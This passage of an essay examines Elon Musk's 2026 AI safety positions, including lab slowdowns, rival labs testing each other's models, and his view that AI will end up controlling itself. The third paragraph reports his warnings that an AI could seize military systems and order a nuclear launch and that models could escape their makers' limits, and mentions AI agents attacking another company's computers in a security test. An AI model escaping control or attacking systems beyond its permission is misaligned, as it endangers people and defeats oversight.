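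The two positions fit together in principle, because extra time is useful only if somebody spends it on safety research. Musk paid for such research in 2015, but in 2026 he ran a company where the index's reviewers found no real safety team. If SpaceXAI only slowed down, it would mainly give others time to solve the problem.

His support also required little of him. In July the Future of Life Institute had criticized Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for backing a slowdown only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and outsiders could verify it. None of the three would go first. Musk was in much the same position, having explained a few weeks earlier why his company had to get there before the others. A laboratory chief can consistently hold both views if he prefers that everyone slow down but wants to be ahead if they do not.

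The Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* ("A witty reply from Elon Musk to the AI threat") that Musk proposed that the leading laboratories test each other's new models before release, starting as soon as possible. He thought China might agree to take part. When someone asked whether everyone would be dead in ten years, he joked that everyone would die someday, but added that an AI system might take over military systems and order a nuclear launch. He mentioned that OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test, and warned that advanced models could escape the limits their makers set.

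In October he explained the idea to his biographer, Isaacson, in an interview that TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi* ("Musk said AI will control itself in the future") summarizes. He said a regulatory agency would take a long time to set up, whereas a company could simply call its rivals and ask them to try its new model. He trusted the rivals to be honest. If one reported that it had designed a nuclear bomb with the model, he said, the developer would fix the problem before release.

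Competitors have the skill to find such faults, and some would be eager to. But they would also have reasons to exaggerate a rival's faults or, if every company depended on the others' approval, to go easy on one another. The 2015 grant program avoided this problem because its researchers did not work for the companies they might embarrass. Mutual testing would also require SpaceXAI to show its competitors far more than it had shown the institute, whose survey it had not answered that summer.

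In the same interview Musk said he did not think even rich people would control AI in the end, because it would control itself. In 2015 he had paid for research on how people could stay in control of AI, including Russell's work on machines that let their owners switch them off. If Musk now believes no one will be in control, the remaining question is whether AI will treat people well, which the institute's first grantees were also working on.
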